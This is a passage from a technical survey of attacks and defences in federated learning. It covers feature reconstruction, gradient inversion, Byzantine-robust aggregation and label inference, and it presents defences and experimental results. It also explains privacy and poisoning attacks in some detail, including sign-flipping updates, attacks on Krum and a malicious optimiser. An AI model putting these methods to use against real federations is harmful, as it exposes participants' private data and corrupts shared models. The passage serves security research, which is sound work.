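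In the earlier calculation, the scores were 0.6 and 0.4. If the random multipliers are 4.6 and 2.2, the bank receives 2.76 and 0.88. It knows the possible multipliers and that the true scores add up to 1, so it can work out that the higher score was between 0.5 and 0.74. This puts the hidden feature between about 0.63 and 1.94, whereas with the unmultiplied scores the bank knew it was 1.13.

Madabushi and colleagues tested the defence on five datasets. In the middle one of three attack settings, the defence raised the mean squared error of Luo's generator from 0.10 to 20.5 on handwritten digits and from 0.23 to 6.5 on census income data. The model's accuracy didn't change. Adding noise for differential privacy raised the error only to about 1 and greatly reduced accuracy on most of the datasets.

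These large errors exaggerate the protection. If the features run from 0 to 1, as in Luo's experiments, an attacker who always guesses 0.5 never has an error above 0.25. An error of 20 means the generator is producing impossible values, and an attacker who noticed this could discard them and use the fixed guess. The results show that the distortion breaks the existing attack, but an attack designed for distorted scores might do better.

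The defence has other limits, some of which Madabushi and colleagues state themselves:

- The coordinator draws new random numbers for each request, so repeated requests for one customer wear the protection down. In the example, the smallest value released for the higher score would approach $3.4 \times 0.6 = 2.04$, and the bank could divide by 3.4. The active party is normally the one that requests predictions, so someone else has to enforce a limit.
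- The coordinator must be honest. In the basic protocol the active party calculates the scores itself, which leaves nobody to distort them.
- The defence preserves the ranking but not the probabilities. A bank that only approves or rejects loans loses nothing, but one that sets interest rates needs to know whether the chance of repayment is 0.69 or 0.95. The paper does bound how far the distances between scores can shift, but the bound applies only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.41.

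### Features behind an unknown bottom model

Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights applied to the other party's features. They consider this realistic because companies want to inspect and explain a model before they rely on it. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning*, list this knowledge among the strong assumptions of earlier attacks. They study the basic protocol, in which each party keeps its bottom model secret.

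In this setting, the passive party holds part of a neural network's first layer. It multiplies its features $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and sends $z = Wx$ to the active party. The active party knows neither $W$ nor $x$, and many combinations of the two give the same $z$. For example, a shop with features $(3, 4)$ and weights $(1, 2)$ sends $3 + 8 = 11$, and a shop with features $(5, 0)$ and weights $(2.2, 0.4)$ also sends 11.

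One might expect the difference to show up as training changes the weights, but it doesn't. The second pair comes from the first by a rotation $U$, which turns $x$ into $Ux$ and $W$ into $WU^\top$. Rotating both leaves the product unchanged, because $U^\top U$ is the identity. If the active party returns the gradient $g$, the rotated weights become

$$WU^\top - \eta\, g\,(Ux)^\top = (W - \eta\, g\, x^\top)\,U^\top.$$

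These are the updated original weights, rotated in the same way, so every later message will match too. There are infinitely many rotations, so Ye, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the active party can't recover arbitrary features. This holds even if the active party sends false gradients, because the proof allows any $g$. It also holds during prediction, when the weights stay fixed.

This doesn't contradict Luo's results. An attacker who knows that the weights are $(1, 2)$ can rule out the rotated version, so the outcome depends on access to the bottom model, not on whether the attack happens during training or afterwards.

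The proof also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the features. If one of them takes only the values 0 and 1, such as whether a patient has a symptom, almost any rotation would turn it into other numbers. The attacker can use this. Suppose the shop's features are the number of orders and whether the customer has a premium membership, and its bottom model produces these embeddings:

| Customer | Orders | Premium member | Embedding |
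|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 1 | (8, 5) |
| Ben | 14 | 0 | (14, 14) |
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Dev | 9 | 0 | (9, 9) |

The bank sees only the last column. It looks for two weights that make the weighted sum of each customer's two numbers either 0 or 1. Two equations determine the two weights, so the bank can start by guessing the values for two customers. If it guesses 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, the weights amount to subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by 3, which gives 1 for Chloe and 0 for Dev. Guessing 1 for both Ana and Ben gives Chloe about 0.71, so that guess must be wrong. Guessing 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben also fails, and guessing 0 for both gives only the trivial solution of 0 for everyone. The bank now has the membership column, although it may have to work out what the column stands for.

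With $d$ features, the bank has to try $2^d - 1$ guesses, however many customers there are. Ye, Jiang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable combination exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But this result concerns the worst case as the problem grows, and it offers no protection when there are few features. A computer can try all 4,095 guesses for 12 features almost at once, while 60 features would require about a billion billion guesses.

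The 2024 journal version tested the attack on six datasets, including bank, credit and COVID-19 data, in which the passive party had 6 to 12 features. The attack recovered every binary feature with 100% accuracy. Random noise in the embeddings makes the equations inexact, so the attacker looks for the best fit instead. Moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1) reduced the attack's accuracy to 62% on the credit data but only to 98% on the COVID-19 data. On a dataset about forests, the attack was still 67% accurate with noise of 0.9, which also reduced the model's own accuracy from 95% to 78%.

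Ye, Jiang and colleagues propose misleading the attacker's search instead. The passive party compresses its real features slightly and adds random 0-or-1 columns as decoys. One decoy isn't enough because the attacker can find it, keep only the customers with the same decoy value and search again. With about $\log_2 n$ decoys for $n$ customers, hardly any two customers have the same values in every decoy column. The defense reduced the attack's accuracy to about 50%. Model accuracy changed little on most datasets but fell from 70.2% to 67.3% on monkeypox data.

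The rotation argument still works for deeper bottom models, because the later layers receive the same values from the first layer. But the search relies on the embeddings being weighted sums of the features, so it doesn't carry over directly to bottom models with nonlinear layers.

### Recovering samples from a mixed update

When data is split by samples, the server is the main observer, because clients receive only the averaged model. The server knows every parameter of the model that a client trained, so it has no uncertainty about $W$. Recovering data is still difficult because each update mixes many samples and often several training steps. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives this mixing as one reason why data split by features is generally more exposed.

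A model's last layer usually adds a constant to each class score, and the gradient for these constants is the label formula, $p - e_y$, averaged over the batch. For the sample in the earlier example, the formula gives $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$. A second sample with the same probabilities but true class 1 gives $(-0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$. The server sees their average, $(-0.3, 0, 0.3)$, in which the entry for class 2 is no longer negative. In a feature split, the passive party would receive both lists separately, however large the batch.

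But mixing doesn't always hide the samples. Attempts to recover them from an update are called gradient inversion. Suppose the model starts with a fully connected layer, in which each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of all the features and outputs zero unless the result is positive. If Ana is the only customer in the batch who activates a neuron, its weight gradients are her features times some number $c$, and the gradient for its constant is $c$. With features 6 and 0.05 and $c = 0.2$, the server receives 1.2, 0.01 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third recovers her features. If Ben also activates the neuron, the division gives a blend of the two customers' features.

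Researchers long assumed that a server following the protocol could exactly recover only a batch of one, until *SPEAR* (2024) did so for larger batches. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) went further by using each recovered sample to recover others. After recovering Ana's sample, the server tries each possible label until her calculated gradient matches the one it received, which also confirms that the sample is real and not a blend. It then subtracts her contribution from the gradients. For neurons that only Ana and Ben had activated, only Ben's contribution remains, so the server can recover his sample next.

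The test used a randomly initialised network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table gives the share of samples that an honest-but-curious server recovered from one gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion data, in table form) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
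| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The recovered samples are exact and come with their labels, but the method fails quickly once the batch is too large. A dishonest server that adjusts the model beforehand can recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred samples on many of the datasets. These results all cover a single gradient step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave two cases to future work: federated averaging, which uses several local steps, and networks that start with a convolutional layer.

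For other networks, the server can start from a random image, calculate the gradient it would produce, and keep changing the image until that gradient resembles the client's. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that the mismatch between the two gradients has a single lowest point, which is a simplification for neural networks, but larger batches and images were also harder to recover in their experiments. They concluded that taking several local training steps is itself a defence.

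Modern image models resist this attack even with one image per batch. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, gave the attacker the correct label and tried five current architectures at full resolution. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure. Three object detectors revealed nothing useful in their normal training mode. They also compared a small step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same size. In 88% to 97% of cases, at least one random step improved the match more, so the gradient gave the attacker almost no information about which direction to move in. The study excluded attackers who have a separate model of what the client's images look like, who can do considerably better.

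Local steps aren't a complete defence either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) examines vision models in which clients train only a small set of added parameters. Each client had 16 images and took between two and eight steps before sending its update. The local steps generally made inversion harder, but one attack that used extra information about image layout kept improving as the number of steps increased.

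Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the shared weights might allow one participant to reconstruct another's private information, and the project was not extended. The findings on image models don't settle whether the authority was too cautious, because the pilot used tabular patient records. Networks for such data often begin with a fully connected layer, which exact recovery requires. The risk to patients would depend on the type of model, the batch size and the number of local steps between updates.

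## What mathematics shows about tolerating a dishonest party

The leaks described so far mostly occur when everyone follows the protocol. A dishonest party can also send false values, which may ruin the result for everyone else. An honest majority can outvote that party only if the parties' numbers are comparable. They generally aren't when each party holds different features, so the known guarantees for this setting rely on overlap between the parties' data instead.

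### Outvoting a false update

Suppose five clients send the updates 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.05 and 50 for one parameter. Their mean is 10.81, about ten times what the four honest clients reported. An attacker who knows the other updates can even choose the result: by sending −19.05 instead of 50, the fifth client makes the mean exactly −3. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted sum has this weakness. If the server gives client $i$ the weight $\lambda_i$, client $n$ can force any result $U$ by sending

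$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of a few false updates. Three common rules all return 1.05 in this example:

- The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values separately for each parameter and takes the middle one.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, here 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1.
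- Krum compares whole updates and picks the one with the closest neighbours.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, a rule for selecting one update when some clients are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything at all. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ are dishonest, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. With five clients and one attacker, each total covers two neighbours. The total for 1.05 is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$, and the total for 50 is about 4,787.

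Two attackers could exploit a simpler rule that measured each update's distance to all the others. If the four honest clients send the same values as before and one attacker sends 1,000, the other can send 200.81. The server would select 200.81 because it is the mean of all six numbers, and the mean has the smallest total squared distance to them. Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates.

All three rules assume that the honest clients are estimating the same quantity. In Blanchard and colleagues' proof, the honest updates are independent random draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analyses the median and the trimmed mean, likewise assumes that all data comes from one distribution. Under these assumptions, honest updates cluster around the true gradient, and the server only has to find that cluster.

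Honest clients also have to be in the majority. The original proof for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so five clients for one attacker. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule so that $n > 2f$ is enough, which means three clients for one attacker. No rule can do better. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by a coefficient $\kappa^*$: the squared distance between its output and the honest clients' average, divided by the spread of the honest updates, in the worst case. They show that every rule with a finite coefficient needs $n > 2f$ and has

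$$\kappa^* \geq \frac{f}{n - 2f}.$$

With one attacker among 100 clients, the minimum coefficient is about 0.01. With one among three, it is 1, so the squared error can be as large as the honest clients' spread. With one among two, no finite coefficient exists, so no other rule would solve the problem that the two regional banks have with the median.

The common rules have coefficients well above this minimum. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, and Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. For five clients and one attacker, the universal minimum is 0.33. By their formulas, MultiKrum's coefficient is between 1.3 and 4.4 when it averages four updates, and Krum's is between 1 and 7.8.

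### When honest clients disagree

Suppose the fifth client is an honest bank in a farming region and its true update is 3.0. The mean of all five updates is 1.41, but the median is still 1.05, so the bank's data has little effect on it. The server can't determine whether 3.0 comes from unusual customers or from an attacker. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) starts from this difficulty and concludes that any useful guarantee has to assume some similarity between honest clients.

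The standard assumption limits how far the honest clients' gradients $\nabla \mathcal{L}_i$ differ from their average $\nabla \mathcal{L}$. The mean squared difference may be at most

$$G^2 + B^2 \,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, and $B$ covers the part that grows with the gradient. Gaucher and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee in the worst case unless

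$$\frac{f}{n} \leq \frac{1}{B^2 + 2}.$$

The limit is the familiar one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$, and one tenth when $B^2 = 8$. Even below the limit, an error proportional to $G^2$ remains however long training lasts. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, raising $B$ from 0 to 1 doubles the theorem's lower bound on the squared gradient.

Such limits arise because the server cannot tell some situations apart. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different best models for which a robust aggregator returns the same result. For example, a server might receive the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 from five clients, up to two of which may be lying. The honest values could be 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33, or 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.67. Any single estimate of the honest mean is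 wrong by at least 0.67 in one of the two cases.

Even modest disagreement among honest parties can let attackers reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires*, a 2019 paper on breaking these defences, gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, and the median becomes −0.1, which has the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* also describes an attack on Krum in which all the attackers send the same small multiple of the honest mean with its sign reversed. Because these updates are identical, they have very close neighbours, and under certain conditions Krum selects one of them.

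Recent papers agree that clients in federated learning usually have different data. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), most guarantees assume that honest updates cluster tightly, but an honest client that sees only some of the classes can produce a gradient pointing in a different direction. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) notes that false updates are easier to detect when clients have similar data, but that such similarity is rare in federated learning.

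*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) reports a small simulation in which synthetic data was divided unevenly among 20 clients, five of which reversed and doubled their updates. Accuracy was 84.1% without the attack. Under attack, it was 67.7% with ordinary averaging and 76.7% with the trimmed mean. Always guessing the most common class would have scored about 70%, so the trimmed mean recovered only part of the benefit of training. When the clients also added noise for differential privacy, accuracy with the trimmed mean fell to 65.1%.

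The number of clients matters in each round as well as overall. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that if the server picks one client per round, a dishonest client has full control whenever it is picked. With a tenth of the clients dishonest, the chance of avoiding all of them for 100 rounds is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Picking more clients solves this. By their formula, 35 clients per round are enough to keep the number of dishonest clients at 14 or fewer in every one of 500 rounds, with 99% probability. This is easy for a server with thousands of phones but impossible for a federation of three hospitals, which has too few clients.

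### Adding evidence of different kinds

In a feature split, honest parties send different values because they describe different features. For example, a model might add three parties' contributions to get the log-odds that a customer repays a loan, which the logistic function converts to a probability. If the parties send −2.0, 0.3 and 0.4 for one customer, the sum is −1.3 and the probability is about 0.21. If the third party sends 6.0 instead, the sum is 4.3 and the probability is about 0.99.

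This top model is a weighted sum, so one party can force any total if it knows the other contributions, by the same algebra as in Blanchard and colleagues' proof. Even without knowing them, it can usually change the decision by sending a large enough number.

The median is 0.3 both before and after the attack, but it doesn't help because 0.3 isn't an estimate of anything. The party that sent −2.0 may have seen large unpaid debts, and the other two contributions are slightly positive because those parties have no information about debts. In this example, robust aggregation with a median or trimmed mean would stop the attack, but it would also discard the most important evidence for predicting a default.

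Limiting each party's range is a better option. If the active party restricts every contribution to between −2.5 and 2.5, the attacker can raise the sum only to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. That is still enough to change a decision, and a limit below 2.0 would also weaken honest warnings like the −2.0.

### Finding the embeddings that fit together

A defender can instead use relationships between the parties' embeddings. Liu, Xie and colleagues proposed this for feature-partitioned learning in *RVFR* (2021), and Liu and colleagues developed it further in CoPur (2022), the sensor system that can fill in missing embeddings. Both papers note that the parties have no obvious redundancy, so robust aggregation doesn't carry over. They assume a less obvious kind of redundancy, in which the honest embeddings, joined into one list of numbers, always lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than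 the list has entries.

For example, suppose three sensors each send one number, and honest readings always have the form $(t, 2t, 2t)$, so the surface is a line. If the active party receives $(2, 4, 20)$, the point $(2, 4, 4)$ differs from it in one reading, $(10, 20, 20)$ differs in two, and every other point on the line differs in all three. The best explanation is that the third sensor is wrong, so the active party replaces 20 with 4.

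In general, let $h$ be the list that the active party receives and $h_i$ the part from party $i$. The method looks for the point $l$ on the surface that disagrees with the fewest parties:

$$\min_{l \,\in\, \text{surface}} \; \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{h_i \neq l_i\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Minimising this count is NP-hard, so both papers replace it with the total size of the disagreements:

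$$\min_{l \,\in\, \text{surface}} \; \sum_i \|h_i - l_i\|_2.$$

In the example, the total is 16 at $t = 2$ and 24 at $t = 10$, so the answer is still $t = 2$, as it would be if the false reading were 2,000. Choosing the nearest point on the line by ordinary distance would instead give $t \approx 5.6$ for a false reading of 20, and the error would grow as the false reading moved further from the true one.

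Minimising the total disagreement can fail where minimising the number of disagreeing sensors succeeds. Suppose honest readings have the form $(t, 2t, 5t)$ and the true value is $t = 2$, but an attacker at the third sensor sends 50 instead of 10. Only one sensor disagrees with $t = 2$, while two disagree with $t = 10$. However, the total disagreement is 40 at $t = 2$ and only 24 at $t = 10$, so minimising the total would accept the attacker's reading and change the two honest ones. In this example, rescaling the readings so that each varies by the same amount would prevent the error.

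The surface itself comes from an autoencoder, a network that squeezes the joined embeddings into a shorter list and then expands it again. The points that it reproduces unchanged form the surface. Unlike CoPur, RVFR doesn't rely on training being free of attacks. It allows for a backdoor, a hidden rule that one party plants during training, and has four stages:

1. The active party trains each bottom model separately with a temporary top model, so a malicious party can't disturb the others.
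2. It fits the autoencoder to all the embeddings while allowing a few customers to be outliers.
3. It corrects each customer's embeddings by the method above.
4. It trains the final top model on the corrected embeddings.

The second stage relies on the poisoned customers being rare. For flat surfaces, Liu and colleagues prove in the RVFR paper that the autoencoder finds the right surface if the poisoned share $\beta$ satisfies

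$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \leq \frac{9}{121\,\mu r},$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu$, which is at least 1, is larger when a few customers alone define a direction. With ten dimensions, the proof covers at most about 0.7% poisoned customers. There is no such proof for curved surfaces, which neural networks generally produce.

### The condition for recovery

Once the active party has the right surface, both papers prove that the method recovers the honest embeddings exactly under a certain condition. Take any two different points on the surface and call their difference $v$, with $v_i$ the part belonging to party $i$. The method tolerates $q$ dishonest parties if, for every such $v$ and every set $Q$ of $q$ parties,

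$$\sum_{i \notin Q} \|v_i\|_2 > \sum_{i \in Q} \|v_i\|_2, \qquad q < \frac{M}{2},$$

where $M$ is the number of parties that send embeddings. In words, any two possible sets of honest embeddings must differ more among the remaining parties, taken together, than among any $q$ of them.

The proof in the *Supplemental Material for CoPur* compares the true point with another point on the surface. The true point has no disagreement with the honest parties, so moving to the other point adds $\|v_i\|$ of disagreement with each of them. The move can reduce the disagreement with each dishonest party by at most $\|v_i\|$. The condition guarantees that the total increase exceeds the total reduction, so the true point has the lowest total disagreement.

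For two parties, $q < 1$, so the guarantee covers no dishonest party. For three or four parties, it covers at most one. Robust aggregation in a sample split has the same limits because it also needs an honest majority. But most real designs for feature-partitioned learning have only two parties, so the guarantee doesn't help them.

Below that ceiling, the number of dishonest parties the method can tolerate depends on how much the parties' features overlap. If all the parties hold copies of the same features, every $v_i$ is the same and the condition reduces to $M - q > q$, so the method tolerates any dishonest minority. If the parties' features are completely independent, two customers can differ in only one party's features. Then $v_i$ is zero for every other party, and the condition fails for that one party no matter how many others there are.

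In the independent case, a dishonest party can send the embedding of a different, plausible customer. No method that uses only the embeddings can detect this, because honest parties could have sent the same list.

With three parties, one of which may be dishonest, exact recovery is possible only if each party's embedding determines the other two. Suppose honest embeddings are $(a, b, c)$ for some customers and $(a, b', c')$ for others, and the active party receives $(a, b, c')$. Either the third party is lying about a customer of the first kind, or the second party is lying about one of the second kind, and the active party cannot tell which. By the same argument, in a federation of $M$ parties with $q$ attackers, the embeddings of any $M - 2q$ parties must determine the rest. With ten parties and one attacker, for example, any eight must determine the other two. This requirement follows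 from the recovery condition, so it applies to any method that promises exact recovery from the embeddings alone.

Detecting a lie requires less overlap between what the parties send than correcting it does. Suppose two parties send $x$ and $y$, and a third sends $x + y$. If one of them lies, the numbers no longer add up, but the active party can't tell who is responsible. It could then refuse to make a prediction or ask for an investigation.

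An active party with features of its own can also trust its own embedding, so in the two-party loan example, the bank only needs to check the shop's. To correct a false embedding, however, the bank would have to treat the shop's embedding as missing and work it out from its own data. If the bank can always do that exactly, it can make predictions without the shop.

### Whether useful features are hard to check

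These results support the earlier argument that features worth adding are hard to check. An exact guarantee against even one dishonest party holds only in federations where the other parties could reconstruct that party's embedding. In that case, the party may have been useful during training, but its embedding adds no information to a prediction.

Real features are usually partly predictable. Suppose the other parties' data suggests that the third contribution to the log-odds should be about 0.4, give or take 1. A value of 6.0 would stand out, but 1.4 would look normal and still raise the probability of repayment from 0.21 to 0.43. The attacker can hide a lie in the part of its contribution that the others can't predict, which is also the new information it brings. This is an inference from a simple model, though CoPur's theorem for imperfect surfaces lends it some support. The theorem allows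 honest embeddings to be slightly off the surface and guarantees recovery only to within some error.

The argument has exceptions. Predictable features can still be useful, since two sensors that measure the same movement with independent errors are more accurate together than either one alone. Unpredictable features may be useless if they are unrelated to the label, and an attacker cannot exploit them if the top model ignores them. *Reliable Vertical Federated Learning in 5G Core Network Architecture* (2025) allows the parties' feature sets to overlap, which could provide some redundancy without anyone having to predict one kind of data from another.

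The bank also has evidence that doesn't depend on overlap, because it eventually learns who repaid. If the shop's embeddings stop improving predictions, the bank will notice after enough loans. This catches a party that lies often, but not one that lies about a single applicant.

### Tests on tagged photos and phone sensors

The RVFR experiments used the tagged photos in NUS-WIDE. The last party, which held text features, planted a backdoor so that the model would predict "buildings" whenever a particular tag was present. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary samples and the attack success rate.

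| Defence | Accuracy, 4 parties | Attack success, 4 parties | Accuracy, 2 parties | Attack success, 2 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 49.3% | 86.6% | 99.3% |
| Noise added to gradients | 85.3% | 31.7% | 82.4% | 35.3% |
| Only some gradient entries sent | 86.2% | 12.7% | 84.4% | 23.5% |
| RVFR | 83.5% | 3.6% | 86.2% | 9.5% |

RVFR did best against the backdoor in both settings, but its recovery theorem doesn't cover the two-party result. It probably did well there because its second stage still worked. That stage separates rare poisoned samples from the many normal ones, which doesn't require an honest majority of parties. The tests used an attack that Liu, Yi and Chen had designed before RVFR existed. An attacker who knew about the defence might choose a more common trigger or embeddings closer to the surface.

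For CoPur, Liu and colleagues tested attacks after training. Besides NUS-WIDE, they used ExtraSensory, a dataset of phone and watch measurements. They divided the sensors among ten parties and had the model predict whether the user was sitting.

In the targeted attack, the attacker knew the whole top model and the other parties' embeddings, and used gradients to find a false embedding that produced a chosen answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not easily get this information, so they also designed a feature-flipping attack that doesn't need it. The dishonest party reverses the sign of its own embedding and multiplies it by a number such as 10. In the loan example, the party whose warning was −2.0 would send 20. This attack is much cruder than the dominating inputs that Pang and colleagues study, but any participant could carry it out.

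The next table shows the accuracy under attack. "Projection" means running the received embeddings through the autoencoder without looking for the dishonest party.

| Data and attack | No defence | Projection | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, no attack | 83.5% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| Sensors, 1 of 10 targeted | 40.4% | 53.6% | 79.0% |
| Sensors, 1 of 10 flipped | 69.6% | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Sensors, 1 flipped and 2 missing | 60.1% | 68.8% | 80.1% |
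| Photos, 1 of 4 targeted | 4.5% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Photos, 1 of 4 flipped | 68.4% | 64.3% | 82.1% |
| Photos, 1 flipped and 1 missing | 61.7% | 52.1% | 74.1% |

Projection's weakness is clearest against flipping. On the photos it did worse than no defence, as expected of a method whose error grows with the size of the corruption. Adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks in advance, came close to CoPur against flipping on the photos (80.8%) but failed against the targeted attack (8.0%).

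With ten parties, the theorem covers at most four dishonest ones. In the experiments, CoPur kept its accuracy when three parties flipped their embeddings, but its accuracy dropped clearly with four. The three attackers held the phone's status, readings of the surroundings such as light, and the time of day. The parties with motion sensors were all honest, and their data are probably the most useful for detecting sitting and the most closely related to each other. Liu and colleagues found that losing the phone's accelerometer reduced accuracy more than losing its status data, so a test in which several parties with motion sensors were dishonest would have been harder.

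These experiments don't show whether real embeddings satisfy the recovery condition. Liu and colleagues don't give a method for calculating how much overlap a trained system has, and leave that to future work.

### Auditing instead of correcting

An active party can also audit how a suspect computed its embeddings. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) proposes efficient audits to catch parties that tamper with predictions. Such audits don't depend on overlap between the parties, so they work even with two parties whose features are independent, provided the auditor can get evidence from the suspect's side. Like cryptography that forces correct computation, an audit would still miss false input features unless the auditor could see the original records.

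Rechecking every prediction would take a lot of computation, and random checks mainly catch frequent cheating. If a party falsifies 1% of its embeddings, an auditor who rechecks 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the party falsifies a single embedding among a million, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

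## Experiments on recovering private labels, features and models

Audits catch parties that break the protocol, but a curious party can follow it exactly and study what it receives. With simple models, it can read labels from the signs of its gradients or solve equations for hidden features. Trainable top models and deeper bottom models prevent most of these direct methods, so researchers have tested attacks on them experimentally. The results depend heavily on what data the attacker starts with, which ranges from only its own features to thousands of complete records.

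### Completing a trained bottom model

Most later work on label inference starts from the attack in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). During training, a passive party's bottom model learns to produce embeddings that help predict the labels. In the loan example, the shop never sees the bank's top model, but it keeps a bottom model that has learned to separate good borrowers from bad ones as far as shopping data allows.

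The attack, called model completion, adds new output layers to this bottom model and trains the result on a few labelled samples. The training is semi-supervised, so the network also guesses labels for the attacker's unlabelled samples and learns from those guesses. The attacker can then predict the label of anyone whose features it has, including people who weren't in the training data. Fu and colleagues think the few labels are easy to get, since a company could buy them from its own employees.

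The attack was tested on six datasets, with the features split between two parties. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 contain small photos, each cut in half. Yahoo Answers contains text, Criteo contains advertising clicks, and BHI contains breast tissue images. The attack columns give accuracy on the training samples, and the last column gives the joint model's accuracy on new samples.

| Dataset | Classes | Labels known to attacker | Model completion | With malicious optimiser | Joint model |
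|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (five guesses allowed) | 100 | 400 | 62.7% | 67.3% | 75.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 40 | 72.1% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 100 | 63.4% | 64.2% | 71.7% |
| Criteo | 2 | 100 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| BHI (F1 score, which suits unequal classes) | 2 | 70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 with an untrained bottom model to test how well an attacker could infer labels from its own features alone. With the same 40 labels, accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 80.2% with the trained one. With ten labels, one per class, it was 11.6% instead of 65.5%, and guessing would give 10%. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from the joint training. The completed model's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 63.0% on new photos, probably because the trained bottom model had partly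 memorised the labels of individual training samples.

The attacker also needs useful features. On Criteo, model completion hardly worked when the attacker held an eighth of the features. Adding parties also weakens the attack, because each party holds a smaller share of the features. On BHI, a stronger version of the attack kept an F1 score above 0.70 with up to eight parties, but scored only 0.64 with ten. When the attacker secretly added two features that overlapped with other parties' data, its score rose to 0.76, so the overlap that helps an active party check embeddings can also help an attacker.

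The stronger version uses a malicious optimiser, which speeds up the training of the attacker's bottom model so that the top model comes to rely on it more. For each parameter, the optimiser keeps a running average $v$ of the gradient and compares it with the previous value:

$$r = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{v}{v_{\text{last}}}, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = r\, v_{\text{last}}.$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 1$ and kept $r$ within fixed limits. If the last value was 0.10 and the new average is 0.10, then $r = 2$ and the parameter moves twice as fast. If the new average is −0.05, the direction has reversed, so $r = 0.5$ and the parameter slows down. This adjustment avoids the overshooting that a high learning rate would cause. The joint model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%, and its score on BHI rose slightly, so an active party that monitored only performance would have had little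 reason for suspicion.

Fu and colleagues tried four defences that alter the gradients before the active party returns them:

- adding random noise;
- sending only the largest entries;
- combining noise, random selection and a size threshold;
- rounding each entry to one of a few levels.

None of the defences stopped the optimiser attack without an unacceptable loss of accuracy in the joint model. Reducing the attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25% lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 60% with rounding, and to about 40% with the combined method. The attack works better when the bottom model is better trained, so a defence that keeps the bottom model from learning also makes it less useful to the active party.

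### What bottom models learn about labels

In their 2026 re-examination of these attacks, Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that bottom models learn the labels. They argue that bottom models mainly extract features and the top model connects these to the labels. In their view, the attacks succeed because the natural groups in the data happen to match the labels.

Their first evidence is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a layer's output $Z$ and the label $Y$, it is

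$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

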